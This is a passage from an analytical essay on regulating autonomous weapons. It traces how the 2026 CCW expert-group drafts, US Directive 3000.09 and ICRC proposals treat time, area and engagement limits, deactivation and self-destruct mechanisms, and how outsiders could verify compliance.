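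An operator who sees the cyclist from the earlier example on the screen has a duty to abort. If the munition has no link to an operator, nobody sees the cyclist, so the danger never becomes apparent and the duty may never arise. It is disputed whether armies must therefore keep some means of stopping an attack. Delegates argued about this in Geneva on 1 September 2026, at the last session of the CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons under its old mandate. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript with no official status, records the exchange.

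Ireland proposed that people must keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore objected that nobody could usefully intervene in an air-defence system that has seconds to stop an incoming threat. Norway replied that the wording does not demand constant control, but that a person must be able to apply a fresh judgement to the weapon whenever the law requires one.

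Finland pointed out that every weapon passes a point after which no person can abort the attack, and claimed that software on board an autonomous weapon can still abort it "at any point". That claim is too strong, as are the manufacturers' claims of an abort "at any time". But in the last seconds of a dive, software could react sooner than an operator if it recognises the problem.

### The American directive

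US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires developers to show through realistic testing that an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon completes its engagements within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. The 2012 version had a similar clause on time but did not mention area.

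When its intended time runs out, a munition without a link to an operator can only end the engagement. If it has a link, the operator can let it continue, which gives the operator a reason to look at the area again.

The clause sets no limit in hours or kilometres. It permits a nine-hour search if the commander intends one, and fuel then sets the practical limit. It helps against a weapon that exceeds the intended time or area, but it does not prevent a wrong attack within them.

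The American clause on lost communications covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, when they are carried on uncrewed platforms. If communications fail or degrade, for example because of jamming, such a weapon must not select new targets by itself, but it may still strike a target that the operator selected earlier.

An army can avoid the lost-communications clause by fielding the munition as an autonomous weapon from the start. With some exceptions, senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive that review in cases of urgent military need, when an army is also most likely to want munitions that work under jamming.

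The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons does not apply to mines, the simplest kind. The directive also binds only the department that issued it, which can rewrite it without any other state's agreement.

### What the Red Cross wants

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. Since May 2021 it has called for limits on the duration, area and scale of their use, and for human supervision that allows people to intervene and deactivate a weapon in time. It also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

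ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also proposes restricting these weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. In its example, a weapon without this limit could strike a civilian bus that had carried soldiers for a while but had since returned to civilian use.

This restriction would partly serve the same purpose as a time limit. A commander's information about buses may be out of date within an hour, but a tank will almost certainly still be a military object after nine hours. The restriction would not prevent a strike on a fake radar parked beside a school.

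On 1 September, the ICRC's delegate to the expert group argued against weakening the draft measures, noting that they set no precise limit in hours or square kilometres. The delegate said the measures were general enough to let armies settle the details, and that making them optional would leave them meaningless. The ICRC has not asked the group to adopt a particular number for either limit.

### How the Geneva wording changed

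The CCW's members took up the subject in 2013 by asking for informal expert meetings, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In May 2023 the formal expert group that followed adopted a report saying that states should, "when necessary", limit the types of targets a weapon can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. Each state could decide for itself when such limits were necessary.

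The draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems), was more detailed. Its third part included these two clauses, both governed by the word "should":

- Clause 7B: the people responsible for a weapon can anticipate and control its effects, including by restricting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that the weapon can undertake autonomously.
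- Clause 7D: the weapon can be deactivated in a timely manner "and/or" has a self-destruct, self-deactivation or self-neutralization mechanism.

Another clause, 7E, would have confined the weapons to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a new version on 5 June 2026 and put it into a draft final report on 7 July, as he recounted in another United Nations transcript. On 11 August he sent out further suggestions for discussion, and on 3 September a revised draft. The two clauses changed as follows:

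| Text | Limits on operation | Deactivation |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 report | Target types, duration, area and scale, "when necessary" | Not on the list |
| December 2025 draft | Target types, duration, area, number of engagements | Timely deactivation "and/or" an automatic mechanism |
| July 2026 draft, as Human Rights Watch summarised it | Scale, target types, time, space, number of engagements | Ability to deactivate or neutralize |
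| Chair's suggestions of August 2026 | Scale, target types, duration, area | Ability to deactivate or neutralize in a timely manner |

The third row relies on Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement that urged states to keep or strengthen the July text. By then, the clause restricting targets to military objects had been removed, and the ICRC regretted its removal.

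The August deletion of the phrase on the number of engagements divided delegates. Denmark welcomed it, while Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked the chair to restore the phrase. According to the ICRC, so did Portugal, Ireland and Egypt. Norway conceded that "scale" already covers this, but argued that requiring new authorisation after a certain number of engagements is a very practical way to keep a weapon within what its commander intended.

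The chair said on 3 September that one of the measures in his revised draft was essentially the 2023 language with some clarification, according to a machine-generated United Nations transcript. The transcript omits the letter of the sub-paragraph, but he was most likely describing the clause on limits. The 2023 list did not mention a number of engagements, so the revised draft probably did not either.

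### What states adopted in September

The last formal meeting was on Friday 4 September. The chair stopped the clock that evening so that delegates could finish the text in a side room. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, an AFP report in The Express Tribune, dates the agreement by 128 countries to Saturday 5 September.

UNODA (2026) lists the group's adopted report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. A few days after its adoption, the chair told the committee preparing the CCW's review conference that the report contains a requirement of control and human judgement, with "relevant measures" for exercising them. His summary, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, does not quote the clauses on limits or deactivation. Delegates negotiated informally on the last two evenings, so the drafts are only a guide to the final wording of those clauses.

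If the clause on deactivation survived, it is probably now paragraph 36(e). It was 36(d) in the July draft, but the chair then split the first measure in two, which moved every later one down a letter. Türkiye's statement on 4 September is consistent with this change. Türkiye put on record that 36(d) does not prevent a weapon from acting autonomously within mission parameters that a person has authorised beforehand, including for navigation and self-protection. That reading fits the separate clause that only a person may change a weapon's mission parameters.

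In the same United Nations transcript, the chair also stated how he understood the definition. It depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended and however its crew normally uses it. On that reading, the definition covers a munition with an autonomous mode even if its crew approves every strike, which matters for weapons like the Kargu-2. It also covers a munition that chooses among all objects of a certain class, as the Harpy does with radars. It excludes a weapon sent against a particular group of targets that its users have themselves identified, such as one formation of tanks. The rules therefore seem not to cover a munition that can only follow a lorry its operator has marked, or what that munition does after it loses its link.

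Austria told the preparatory committee that the result fell well short of its expectations. It complained that a few delegations had proposed changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental, and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Austria had already regretted the loss of a paragraph on making, acquiring and transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The chair had removed it because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have.

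### A clause borrowed from the mine rule

The American delegation objected to the phrase "in a timely manner," saying that IHL "does not abstractly impose time limits" on weapons. It suggested borrowing from the CCW's mine protocol to call instead for measures, to the extent feasible, to neutralize or deactivate a weapon when it no longer serves the military purpose for which it was activated.

The delegation is right about the general law. States negotiated the existing treaty deadlines for specific kinds of weapon, such as drifting sea mines in 1907 and scattered anti-personnel mines in 1996. The American wording also has an advantage over a fixed number of hours. If a ceasefire begins ten minutes after launch, the munition no longer serves its purpose and should stop, even if its timer has hours left.

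A Harpy's purpose may be to keep enemy radars switched off, and it serves that purpose for as long as the war lasts. The American text also borrows from the weaker part of the mine protocol, the rule on scattered anti-vehicle mines, but omits the back-up device that rule requires. From 2001 to 2006 the United States had itself tried to remove the feasibility exception for anti-vehicle mines, because it thought the devices were cheap and reliable.

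The United States also proposed a clause on measures, again to the extent feasible, to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement. It reasoned that the law always requires a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects and measures to limit civilian harm, but that deactivating a weapon or intervening during an attack is sometimes impossible. For the clause on limits, however, it wanted firmer wording than the chair's. It argued that people need to limit a weapon's effects where the law requires it, not just that they "can".

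China would have deleted duration, area and scale from the list and kept only the types of targets. It also proposed that designers build in "appropriate deactivation and self-destruction capabilities" as needed. This would put the duty on designers instead of users, which suits self-destruct devices because nobody can add one after launch. The words "as needed" would let each government decide whether its weapons needed these capabilities.

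Israel, Australia and Canada read the listed measures as examples to use where circumstances call for them, while Pakistan, Belgium and Bangladesh wanted them to be obligations. Pakistan's delegate said that if the group could not make the list mandatory, it should at least avoid making it optional. Norway praised the chair's introductory sentence for making the list neither mandatory nor optional. That compromise helped produce consensus, but it leaves a commander unsure whether a time limit is compulsory.

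### Two more years

Campaigners had hoped the November 2026 review conference would open treaty negotiations. Over 70 states, including 66 of the CCW's members, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). But the CCW decides by consensus, so a single member can block a negotiating mandate.

The conference, which ended on 21 November, gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Anews reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding treaty remained open. The UN secretary-general had wanted such a treaty finished by the end of 2026.

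The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. It pointed out that 163 states in a committee of the UN General Assembly had supported a resolution the month before calling for negotiations on an instrument.

Going by the statements that states made in September, the group will find it hard to agree on the legal form:

- Austria wants a binding protocol and thinks that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would settle nothing.
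- Türkiye accepts the September text as a technical reference and opposes any use of it as a step towards a binding instrument.
- Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions and wants each state to choose its own forms of control.
- The United States said that the text was a robust enough basis for further work, but that it had to describe existing law accurately.

States that want binding limits could also negotiate outside the CCW, as they did with anti-personnel mines in 1997. Russia would probably not join the resulting treaty, and other major makers of autonomous weapons might not either.

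### What "and/or" leaves out

The mine protocol requires scattered anti-personnel mines to self-destruct and to have a back-up, with the deadlines and failure rates described earlier. Clause 7D of the December draft listed deactivation in time, self-destruction, self-deactivation and self-neutralization, joined by "and/or", so any one of them was enough to comply.

| | Scattered anti-personnel mines | December 2025 draft | Directive 3000.09 (2023) |
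|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 30 and 120 days | "Timely" | What the commander and operator intended |
| Safeguards | Two | Any one of four | None named |
| Maximum failure rate | Yes | No | No |
| Testing | No test prescribed | Realistic testing, no pass mark | Realistic testing, no pass mark |
| Legal force | Binding on members | None | Binding within one department |

The December draft would have accepted a radio command alone as the means of deactivating munitions. If an army relied on that command for 1,000 munitions and jamming blocked 60% of the links, it could not switch off 600 of them. Giving each munition a timer that fails one time in ten would reduce that to about 60. Adding a battery back-up that fails one time in a hundred would usually leave none, as long as the failures are independent.

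The later wording, that a weapon can be deactivated or neutralized, is even less clear about automatic devices. An army could argue that either a timer or a command link satisfies it, although the two protect against different failures. There is a good case for replacing "and/or" with "and" for a munition that searches for hours.

The mine protocol may already cover some of these weapons. It defines a mine as a munition placed under, on or near the ground that a person or vehicle sets off by presence, proximity or contact. A drone that lands beside a road and waits by itself for a lorry arguably fits this definition. The drone does not fit it while circling above the road looking for the lorry, and no treaty deadline applies during that time.

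### Should the rules contain numbers?

A single time limit would work poorly in an instrument that covers every autonomous weapon. A one-hour limit would not affect a BONUS submunition, which searches for seconds, but would forbid most of what a Harpy does. It would also permit some searches that are riskier than ones it forbids. The munition in the earlier search example had a 39% chance of a wrong attack in half an hour over ground with a rate of 0.01 wrong attacks per square kilometre. Over emptier ground with a rate of 0.0001, it could search for two hours at a risk of about 2%.

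States could limit the risk of wrong attacks instead of the search time. If a rule allowed an average of 0.05 wrong attacks per flight, the same munition could search for five hours over the emptiest ground, for half an hour where the rate is 0.001, and for three minutes where it is 0.01. The December draft contains no such limit. The drawback is that the army would estimate how many lookalikes are in the area and how often its software misidentifies them, and it could estimate low to allow longer flights.

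Commanders can also treat a fixed limit on loiter time as permission to loiter for that long. Under a two-hour limit, a commander whose information was reliable for only twenty minutes could still cite the rule to justify using the full two hours. Any such limit would also do little against someone who lures a munition into attacking in its first ten minutes.

The main argument for numerical limits is that words such as "timely" and "context" leave the decision to whoever is under the most pressure. Sri Lanka's delegate warned that armies could cite the operational context to lower the standard of control. Engineers also need a specific figure to set a timer, which "timely" does not provide.

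Numerical limits suit the devices on a munition better than the length of its search. The right search time depends on the surroundings, such as whether there is a motorway nearby, but these have much less effect on how often a self-destruct mechanism fails. States could therefore set a maximum failure rate for the self-destruct mechanisms on all loitering munitions and leave the search time to the commander, who would have to fix it before launch and record it.

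The cost of testing would then be the obstacle. At the earlier price of $50,000 per Switchblade 300, the 22 failure-free tests needed to support a failure rate limit of one in ten would cost $1.1 million, and the roughly 2,300 needed for one in a thousand would cost $115 million. Testers could cut the cost by using dummy warheads and recovering the airframes, but a recovered airframe with a new battery is a weaker test than a new munition straight from storage.

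A cap on engagements would be the easiest numerical limit to write, but it might restrict very little unless it applied to the whole group launched under one approval. Every loitering munition already meets a limit of one attack per weapon, so a swarm of 50 could comply and still make 50 attacks. The December draft referred to the number of engagements that "LAWS can undertake", which leaves open whether a swarm counts as one system or 50.

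### What outsiders could check

The CCW has no inspectors. Members of its mine protocol exchange reports and meet every year, but nobody tests their mines. A rule on loitering munitions would probably work the same way, so it matters what other states, journalists and clearance teams could find out for themselves.

Anyone with a captured or purchased munition can measure how long its battery lasts and see whether it has a receiver for an abort command and a separate circuit for self-destruction. A limit in software is harder to verify because an update can quickly change it after someone has examined the munition.

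After a wrong attack, the best evidence would be the munition's own record of when it launched, where it flew and whether anyone tried to stop it. According to the ICRC, the July draft required that the weapons' functioning be traceable. But the army that launched the munition would hold most of these records, and any copy on board may be lost if the munition self-destructs.

Outsiders could not verify how carefully an operator looked at the screen or what a commander intended. The American directive's time limit depends on the commander's intention, so only the Pentagon can determine whether a weapon exceeded it.

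When a number is published, outsiders can contradict a government even without inspectors. The Kuwait clearance counts were damaging because the Pentagon had claimed 99.99% reliability, and anyone could compare the two. If a treaty required loitering munitions to be inert within an hour of their last contact, video of one still circling after three hours would be evidence of a violation. If the treaty required only "timely" deactivation, governments could argue over whether three hours was timely.
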